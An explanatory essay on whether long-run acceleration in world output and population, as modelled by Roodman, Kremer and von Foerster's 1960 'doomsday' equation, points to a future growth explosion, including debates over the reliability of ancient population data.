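# Long-run changes in the world growth rate and whether they point to a future growth explosion

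## World output, its growth rate, and what an explosion would mean

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Over the very long run, GWP has grown and its growth rate has risen, though unevenly. Roodman (2020) points out that the human economy sped up markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that hardly anyone foresaw either change. The paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether growth might accelerate again, slow sharply, or reverse.

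The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double. It is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent, so output growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. That is 4 million people each living on $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. The same series gives $741 billion for 1820 and $73.6 trillion for 2019. Output doubled almost nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, or about once every 1,300 years, which is growth of about 0.05 percent a year. Between 1820 and 2019 it doubled about every 30 years, growing 2.3 percent a year. The latest doubling in the series, from 2000 to 2019, took only 19 years. The oldest figures are rough reconstructions,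 but no plausible error in them could account for the fall in doubling time from 1,300 years to 19.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster who takes an inside view works from the specifics of the case at hand. One who takes an outside view starts from the base distribution, the historical spread of outcomes in similar cases. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who, according to Roodman, found in 1979 that adding outside views to inside ones makes forecasts more accurate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed the inside view for over-optimistic planning. Their example was a 1976 project to write a high-school curriculum on decision making in Israel. About a year in, Kahneman asked everyone on the team to write down how long the rest would take. The team's curriculum expert gave much the same figure as the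 others, despite knowing how comparable teams had fared and, when Kahneman asked, ranking this one slightly below them. According to the course notes *The outside view*, the team needed eight years to deliver the textbook, and nobody ever used it.

An inside view of the world economy starts from facts such as slowing population growth and the steady record of the richest countries. Roodman thinks these facts make it reasonable to expect growth of 2.5 percent a year or less by the end of this century. An outside view starts from how the growth rate has changed over thousands of years. Kahneman's team could look at other curriculum projects, but there is only one world economy, so the "similar cases" have to be earlier periods of the same history.

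### An equation for growth that speeds up

Much of the argument about those earlier stretches concerns one short equation. Write y for output and t for time:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. The constant s sets the general pace. The exponent B, the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy.

If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every level of output, and growth is exponential. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the textbook case of bacteria with unlimited food, whose number doubles at a fixed interval of a few hours. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises with output, and each doubling of output multiplies the rate by 2^B. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for GWP, which makes the multiplier about 1.46, so an economy growing at 3 percent would grow at about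 4.4 percent once it had doubled. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, and growth is hyperbolic, though some authors use that word for any B above zero.

Superexponential growth differs from exponential growth in mechanism as well as speed, because it requires the parts of an economy to interact. Two colonies of bacteria that each grow at rate s also grow at rate s combined, even if they have no contact. But if a world with B = 0.55 were split into two equal halves that never traded or exchanged ideas, each half would grow only about 68 percent as fast as the whole did. A positive B therefore implies that people in a larger economy gain something from one another, for instance by copying innovations, and that this gain outweighs the crowding.

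The equation can be solved by collecting the terms in y on one side, as y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrating from a starting level y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

When B is above zero, the right-hand side starts out positive and falls by the same amount every year. It must therefore reach zero, and it does so at the time

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The left-hand side is 1 divided by y^B, which can approach zero only if y grows without limit. So in this equation output becomes infinite at a finite date, the singularity. This happens for any positive B, though a smaller B postpones the date. Since s · y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the years remaining equal 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 3 percent growth, that is 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

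Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years because each takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The table gives the length of successive doublings, in years, for three economies that all start with 3 percent growth.

| Doubling | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.1 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Second | 23.1 | 13.1 | 8.3 |
| Third | 23.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
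| Fourth | 23.1 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 23.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Sixth | 23.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all doublings | no limit | 60.6 | 33.3 |

The three columns are close together for the first doubling. Over twenty years, ordinary booms and slumps would make these economies hard to tell apart. This is one reason the argument about B relies on data that span millennia, though they are poor, rather than on good data that span only decades.

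### Infinity and explosive growth

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation with a positive B must fail before the date when it predicts infinite output. How far output rises before then is a separate question. The term "explosive growth" means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate and fast enough to double the economy in less than three years.

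In the B = 0.55 column, growth passes 30 percent after about six doublings and some 55 years, when output is around 66 times its starting level and the singularity is six years away. If growth followed the curve that far and then levelled off because of some physical or social limit, the world would have gone through a growth explosion without output ever becoming infinite. Roodman suggests reading the projection this way, as a sign that output may yet increase enormously. He also offers a second reading, in which the system is unstable and might as easily collapse if rising activity destroyed some input it depends on.

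The impossibility of infinite output is therefore a weak argument against explosive growth. But the equation could also fail while growth is still far below 30 percent, as it did in the one case where the date it predicted for infinite output has already passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) first proposed the equation for human population. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Researchers who studied animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The paper proposed that a species able to communicate might be different. Its members can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and additional people could then speed up growth.

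To check the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ the number of years left until the singularity. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent. In the notation used above, B is 1 divided by 0.99, or very nearly 1, so this is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes about half of whatever time is left. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The authors also worked out that Charlemagne, given the population evidence of the time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

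The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that the exact day was a joke and that the margin of error did not support such precision. The forecast itself was hardly meant to come true either. The paper's subtitle made it conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and the paper ended with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that humanity should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

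The day has now passed. World population is around 8.3 billion, according to United Nations data cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin 2026). The formula gives about 17 billion for the start of 2016, twice the number alive ten years later. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula also implied population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. In fact the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and, according to Roodman, had fallen by half, to about 1 percent, by 2020. People chose to have fewer children. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that the 1960 paper asked for.

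Accounts differ on when the formula broke down. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), it fit population data until the late 1970s. In the article by Gibbs, the historian Alan MacEachern says it faltered only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population in 1994 was above the formula's prediction.

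Most of this disagreement goes away if we separate the size of the population from its growth rate. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining. For 1968 it is 1.7 percent, below the real growth rate, which was then at its peak of 2.1 percent, so the real population was building up a lead over the forecast. By about 1980 the formula's rate had reached 2.1 percent, while real growth was already slowing. The lead took years to run down, so until the early 1990s the forecast looked successful to anyone who compared only the totals. According to TechSpot, however, the link between population size and growth rate had begun to weaken in the mid-1960s.

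The population curve had fitted some two thousand years of estimates, but the pattern behind it ended within a decade of publication. Population was then growing at about 2 percent a year, and any physical limit on human numbers was still far off. Roodman takes this as a reason for humility in anyone who projects the human trajectory, including those who use the same equation.

It is less clear how much this counts against the same curve for output. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so changes in GWP up to then mostly reflect changes in population. The evidence for a positive B in output therefore comes in large part from centuries when output and population grew at nearly the same rate, and population has since stopped following the curve. If a larger economy grows faster mainly because it has more people to come up with ideas, slower population growth should eventually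 slow output growth too.

Biology limits how fast people can multiply, but no similar limit is known for output per person. Output growth has also not slowed as population growth has. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year, while population growth had fallen to about 1 percent by 2019. Most of the increase must have come from output per person, which the 1960 formula does not include.

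## How world output and population since 10,000 BCE are estimated

Gross world product (GWP) in a given year is the world's population multiplied by average output per person. Statistical offices now measure both, but nobody did for most of the last 12,000 years, so economists have reconstructed the two series from scattered censuses, archaeological evidence and many assumptions.

### Putting the series together

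Roodman takes his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Such estimates draw on ancient censuses and on studies of how many people a given form of farming can feed. The figures for 1500 to 2010 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and later figures come from the United Nations.

For dates before 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses three figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, who multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people. Newer estimates are not obviously better. Roodman checked one from 1984 and found that its stated density and area implied 9.65 million people, but its published total was 0.5 million. Roodman's preferred estimates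 leave out everything before 10,000 BCE, so Deevey's figures affect only the versions that go back a million years.

Estimates of income per person exist for even fewer dates. Maddison estimated world averages for 1 CE, 1000 CE, and a series of dates from 1500 on. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes Maddison's subsistence income of $400 a year. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumes that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population.

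The estimate for 1000 BCE is an example of this method. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises from 4 million to 168 million and income per person from $400 to $467. The atlas puts the population in 1000 BCE at 50 million, which is 68 percent of the way from 4 million to 168 million on a logarithmic scale, since ln(50/4) / ln(168/4) = 0.68. Income per person 68 percent of the way from $400 to $467, also on a logarithmic scale, is 400 × (467/400)^0.68, or $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives a GWP of $22.2 billion.

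The table shows a selection of the results. The growth rates are averages between one row and the next.

| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth since the row above (percent a year) | Basis of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | | Assumed subsistence |
| 5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005 | Interpolation |
| 1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06 | Interpolation |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.13 | Maddison |
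| 1000 CE | 120 | 0.04 | Maddison |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.17 | Maddison |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.31 | Maddison |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.4 | Maddison |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.8 | Maddison |
| 2019 | 73,600 | 3.9 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

Before 1 CE, the output series reflects population almost entirely. Over those 10,000 years output rises 49-fold and population 42-fold. The small difference is growth in income per person, which is interpolated smoothly between an assumed value and a single estimate. Interpolation can also move income in the wrong direction. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

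### De Long's alternative

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, instead estimated ancient incomes from population growth. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus. If food limits population, extra output ends up feeding extra people, so a growing population is a sign that people are living somewhat above subsistence. De Long compared world population growth with Maddison's income figures from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and found that each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person.

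De Long then applied this relationship to earlier population growth, using a series the economist Michael Kremer compiled in 1993. The relationship gives an income of about $340 when population is almost stationary, and about $117 more when population grows by 0.1 percent a year.

De Long also made a large adjustment for new goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which ignores that people in 1800 could not buy antibiotics or a telephone at any price. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and therefore added a further quadrupling of output per person since then, a choice De Long called somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment lowers De Long's estimate of GWP in 1 CE from $68.7 billion to $18.5 billion. The unadjusted figure is not far from Roodman's $78.4 billion.

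Roodman rejects both steps. The $1,165 slope comes from a century in which the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and it may apply poorly to the millennia when those conditions held. It also fits poorly with estimates Maddison published later. From 1 to 1000 CE, De Long's method shows income rising from $404 to $494, while Maddison found a slight fall, from $467 to $453. The quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800, so an adjustment for new goods that starts in 1800 assigns all of this hidden growth to the modern period. That would exaggerate the acceleration the series is supposed to measure.

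Ancient incomes were low, which is much less controversial than their exact level. De Long added evidence of this to a later reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). Well-fed European settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation, growing about 2.5 percent a year, while world population grew about 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BCE to 1345. Skeletons also indicate low incomes, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged some 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both today and before agriculture. Income before 1500 therefore cannot have been very far from subsistence, and most of the uncertainty about ancient GWP comes from uncertainty about population.

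### How large the errors may be

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) reconstructs past population and land use for climate modellers and others who study global change. In *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) give an error band for the population estimate at each date. The bands widen from ±1 percent for 2000 to ±5 percent for 1900, ±25 percent for 1700 and ±75 percent for 1 CE. For 10,000 BCE, their text gives ±95 percent and Roodman reports ±100 percent, so the lower limit is at or near zero. The team based the bands partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on judgement, and does not state how likely the true population is to fall within them. Roodman uses the bands to weight the estimates, so the oldest count about a third as much as modern ones.

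Published estimates agree much more closely than these bands suggest. According to Roodman, they rarely differ by more than 30 percent where they overlap. But the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates. De Long likewise remarked that the closeness of the population series did not make them correct. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps and drew heavily on them for all dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). HYDE takes most of its figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, from Maddison, and from the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci.

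Estimates of early population therefore depend heavily on one atlas, published by McEvedy and Jones in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) argues that, for most countries, the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses, and that economists who rely on them ignore what researchers have learned since. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so an economist who uses their population figures to measure economic growth is partly recovering their assumptions about the economy.

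Although the two series share sources, they differ at one important date, 5000 BCE. Roodman's series has 5 million people then, and HYDE has 19 million, with a range from 2 million to 36 million. This difference changes the shape of the curve, as the average population growth rates in the two series show.

| Period | Roodman's series (percent a year) | HYDE 3.2 (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.029 |
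| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 1–1700 CE | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| 1700–1900 CE | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The population growth rate rises about sixteenfold after 5000 BCE in Roodman's series but does not double in HYDE. In both series, the rate from 1 CE to 1700 is almost the same as in the period before 1 CE, and it rises sharply after 1700.

The figure for 1 CE has a particularly strong effect on estimated growth rates because it ends one period and begins the next. HYDE's central estimate is 232 million. If the true population were 58 million, the bottom of the uncertainty band, growth would have averaged 0.02 percent a year over the five millennia before 1 CE and 0.14 percent from then to 1700, a sixfold acceleration. If it were 406 million, the top of the band, growth would have slowed from 0.06 percent to 0.02 percent.

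Newer releases still rely on older estimates. HYDE reached version 3.5 in June 2025 (Klein Goldewijk 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*). Since version 3.3, it has used radiocarbon dates for the onset of agriculture in Eurasia, according to the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network's *Datasets* page. These dates help show where early farming took place, but not how many people farmed. The statistics site Our World in Data updated its world output series in July 2026, but the historical part still comes from Maddison's 2010 figures and the 2023 edition of their successor, the Maddison Project. *Stadestér 1.0*, a database of more than 41,000 cities since 3000 BCE, offers an alternative to HYDE's population maps, but its maps are based partly on HYDE and on McEvedy and Jones.

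### Garfinkel's critique and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel's informal review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), is the most detailed criticism of using these figures in debates about a growth explosion. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer (1993) had made that claim and supported it with the population series that De Long later borrowed.

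Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's series has the same seven population figures for that period, so the criticism applies to it too. Any pattern that a regression finds in those seven figures may be one that the paragraph's writer had in mind.

Garfinkel also looked at other evidence, including archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed before. Garfinkel judged the best-grounded datasets to be at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. They fitted a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution equally well or better. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, the confidence interval for the scale effect B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Garfinkel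 put little weight on this result, because bad data are no better for refuting acceleration than for establishing it, and concluded that we are largely ignorant about growth rates before modern times.

In the discussion below the review, Roodman objected that much of the review tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero produces a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. The interval rules out a B of 1 but not 0.3 or 0.4.

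Another reply came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, who argued that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700 because the alternative leads to absurd numbers. Suppose output grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, as it does in Roodman's series. If it had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, it would have risen by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

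Given a GWP of $78 billion in 1 CE, this implies a GWP of about $6 million in 10,000 BCE, enough to support about 15,000 people at subsistence. Published estimates of the population at that date range from 1 million to 20 million. These estimates are very uncertain, but hardly enough to make a population of 15,000 plausible.

Christiano also showed that the argument depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE. If that figure is too low, and there was only a doubling between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about 100-fold over the 10,000 years before 1 CE. That is fairly close to the population increases in Roodman's series (42-fold) and HYDE (53-fold). Christiano thought an error of that size in the 1 CE figure was quite possible, so he provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point that the data cannot show whether growth accelerated between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

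Christiano held that if we discard the unreliable figures, we should return to our prior expectations, and that the better data since 1500 clearly show acceleration. Garfinkel answered that the period from 1500 to 1800 is also unclear. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also contributed to a population surge after 1500 that may have been a one-off. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether growth accelerated gradually or in jumps, which ancient population totals are too coarse to settle.

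### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population growth from radiocarbon dates, without relying on the atlas. Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. It then decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone from how much is left. More people leave behind more hearths, bones and food waste, so if archaeologists gather thousands of dates from a region, the number that fall in each century should rise and fall with the population.

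To turn the dates into a curve, researchers first calibrate each measurement, converting it into a spread of possible calendar years, because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. They add the spreads together to get one curve for the region. They then scale up the older part of the curve, since old material has had longer to rot or wash away, and fit a growth model to the result. The curve gives only relative population, which is enough to estimate a growth rate.

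Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, whose inhabitants lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by 0.041 percent a year (standard error 0.003), doubling about every 1,700 years. They compared this with published radiocarbon growth rates for Australia, North America as a whole, and for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming. All were close to 0.04 percent. An older version of HYDE gave 0.043 percent for the whole world between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago.

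Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate of population, and that something common to the whole species, such as climate or biology, kept it low. They also calculated that a small change in fertility would have greatly changed the growth rate. With the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, growth of 0.04 percent a year requires 4.11 births per woman, and 4.15 births would double that rate.

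This fits poorly with steady acceleration. At 0.041 percent a year, the population of Wyoming and Colorado would have grown about 18-fold over those 7,000 years. If each region had followed the growth equation on its own with B at 0.55, that increase would have raised the growth rate nearly fivefold, and the population curve would have bent upward on a logarithmic scale. Zahid and colleagues instead found a nearly straight line with fluctuations around it. Their result is weaker evidence about the world economy, however, because the equation describes a population whose members learn from one another, and foragers in the Rocky Mountains had little or no contact with farmers in Eurasia. They also chose the window in which growth looked exponential. Between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, the curve for the two states levelled off and then fell.

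Other studies do find faster population growth after farming began. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compares radiocarbon dates with the share of immature skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Both measures show growth increasing after the introduction of agriculture, and they are correlated, which supports using radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that the growth rate on the Japanese island of Kyushu shifted about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming.

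The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago, and then declined for a thousand years. Growth followed by decline can leave the average growth rate over several millennia unchanged. Zahid and colleagues allow for this and report short-run rates of growth and decline more than ten times the long-run average.

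These estimates assume that the number of dates tracks the number of people, which may not hold for several reasons. Archaeologists dig more in some places than in others. A famous site may supply dozens of dates for a single camp, so *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, a study of Atlantic Iberia, kept only one randomly chosen date for each 30-year phase of a site. Calibration can create spikes where the carbon-14 content of the atmosphere changed quickly, and Zahid and colleagues used simulations to attribute several of their largest peaks to calibration. Growth estimates also depend on the correction for lost material, without which theirs would have been 0.053 percent instead of 0.041 percent.

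Christiano raised the harder problem that foragers who settle down to farm build, burn and throw away different things, so the number of datable remains per person may change in the same period when researchers want to know whether growth changed. Garfinkel thought there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for choosing between steady acceleration and a one-off transition.

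The method also becomes less useful closer to the present. Archaeologists can date later sites by coins, pottery or written records, so they use radiocarbon less systematically. In the central Mediterranean, the curve is hard to interpret for roughly the last 2,800 years. Radiocarbon dates therefore help little in estimating world population in 1 CE, the number on which the argument between Garfinkel and Christiano depended.

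### What the figures can distinguish

Even errors as large as HYDE's bands would not remove the modern acceleration. Early growth would be about as fast as the bands allow if population rose from 10,000 in 10,000 BCE, near the bottom of HYDE's band, to 740 million in 1700, the top of its band. That growth would still average less than 0.1 percent a year. From 1700 to 1900, even starting from 740 million, population grew about 0.4 percent a year. Output grew faster than population because income per person was also rising.

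The figures from the start of farming to about 1500 fit at least two histories. In one, growth sped up gradually as the world economy became larger. In the other, population grew by about 0.05 percent a year for most of the period, with booms and collapses, and the rate rose only as the modern era began. Estimates of B from these series must therefore rest mostly on a single event, the change from slow growth before 1500 to fast growth since.

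Regions that developed in isolation could in principle supply more cases. The Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia before 1492, so their growth would be an independent test of whether larger populations grow faster. Roodman considered such a test but gave it up for lack of data. McEvedy and Jones give only seven population figures for the Americas from 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE.

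## Why growth might accelerate: theory and its first statistical test

Ancient population figures are too rough to show whether growth sped up gradually before modern times, but economic theory gives a reason to expect that it did. More people come up with more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and they come up with still more ideas.

### Ideas and returns to scale

Every farmer can use the same plough design at once, even though only one at a time can use a given plough. Economists call such a design nonrival. Inventing it costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. In 1990, Paul Romer based a theory of growth on nonrival ideas.

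Suppose output equals the level of technology multiplied by some combination of workers, equipment and land. Because technology is nonrival, a second copy of every farm and workshop would double output using the existing know-how. If technology doubled as well, output would quadruple. Growth can therefore feed on itself if people reinvest part of the output in further inputs, including technology.

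Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population develops more technology because it contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. The number of inventors rises with the number of people, even if no one becomes more inventive.

### Kremer's population equation

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived an equation for population from two assumptions. Output Y depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

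Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is A / p^(1−α).

One assumption comes from Malthus. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, and it adjusts so fast that income stays at that level. For A / p^(1−α) to remain constant, the two growth rates must satisfy

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

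If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people, none of them any richer.

The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. If g is research productivity per person, then

growth rate of A = g · p

Substituting this into the previous line gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] · p

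The growth rate is proportional to population, so B is 1. This is almost the same curve Von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, but Kremer derived it from economic assumptions that other researchers can check separately.

The Malthusian assumption has held up fairly well. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with better technology or more productive land had larger populations but were not significantly richer.

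The assumption about ideas is more doubtful, because it implies that an inventor raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Kremer therefore also considered a rule proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly addition to technology is proportional to p · A^φ. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. Under this rule,

B = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

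With φ at 1, B is 1 as before. With φ at 0, each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, and B is two-thirds if α is two-thirds. A negative φ means that each discovery makes the next one harder. Even then, with the same α, growth accelerates as long as φ is above −2, where B reaches zero.

This limit matters because, as *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out, the model may no longer produce accelerating growth if φ is estimated from recent data. Roodman reports one estimate of −2.1, based on American research since 1930, but it comes from modern laboratories and may be a poor guide to Bronze Age farmers. The limit also depends on land's share of output. If the model includes capital and land's share is a tenth, B stays positive until φ falls to −9.

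### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, regressing the population growth rate in each period on the population at its start. In the simplest version, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The intercept was close to zero, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

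Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. One column gives more weight to long periods because their average growth is less sensitive to temporary shocks.

| Periods included | Long periods weighted more | All periods weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.43 (0.12) |
| Without the 1970s and 1980s | 1.22 (0.11) | 0.91 (0.10) |

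All four estimates are around 1, far above zero. But they differ from one another by more than their standard errors would suggest, and Kremer advised treating them with caution.

Kremer expected measurement error to bias the test against the theory. If a historian puts population too low at one date, growth over the following period looks too fast, so low population appears to go with high growth. This holds for random errors, but not if the people who compiled the figures shared a mistaken picture of how population grew. Kremer considered that possibility, but thought that McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas supplied most of the data, had a different picture, in which population rises after a major invention and then levels off until the next one.

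### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer also used a test that did not require population figures for every few centuries. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. For more than 11,000 years, almost no ideas could pass between them. If all four regions began with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

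By 1500, four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order would be one in 24. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

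Kremer also calculated the density that the equation implies for each region, choosing research productivity so that the Old World figure came out right.

| Region | Land area (million square km) | People per square km around 1500 | Density from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

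The equation reproduces the wide gap between the Old World and Australia, and the lack of a clear gap between Australia and Tasmania, but its estimate for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. It also requires research productivity to be about six times what the regressions on world population indicate. Kremer attributes this discrepancy partly to poor data and partly to differences in land quality and in how far ideas spread within regions.

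This is probably the best evidence that size mattered before the modern era, since exponential growth at a common rate would have left all four regions equally crowded. But there are only four cases, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. The radiocarbon growth rates that Zahid and colleagues compared also fit badly with Kremer's account, because Australia's long-run rate was close to Europe's.

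### The dispute over the data before 1700

Kremer's regressions on the whole series cannot show when the acceleration began. If population had been constant until 1700 and then grown 2 percent a year, a regression would still give a B above zero, because growth would have been faster when population was larger. The theory, unlike the idea of a one-off industrial breakthrough, implies that growth was already speeding up in earlier centuries. To test this, Garfinkel fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, and the interval for B (−0.2 to 0.5) includes zero.

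Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. Population growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073 percent from 1 CE to 1600, so it appears to have accelerated before industrialization. But this doubling depends on a doubtful population figure for 1 CE.

Garfinkel's interval also fits poorly with the simplest forms of the theory. With α at two-thirds, a B of 0.5 or less requires φ to be −0.5 or less, so discoveries would already have been getting harder long before modern science. Garfinkel also suspects that the theory overstates the role of invention. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggests that farming societies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading and improving crops and livestock, accumulating draught animals, and making piecemeal improvements through practice. Some of this required more labour or time, but few new ideas.

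The interval rules out Kremer's estimates, but Roodman objected that it does not rule out every B above zero. Roodman also argued that a test needs an explicit error model, which states how random shocks enter the process. A researcher can then calculate how probable the data are under each theory and compare the two. Without an error model, any curve fits any series, because whatever the curve misses can be counted as error.

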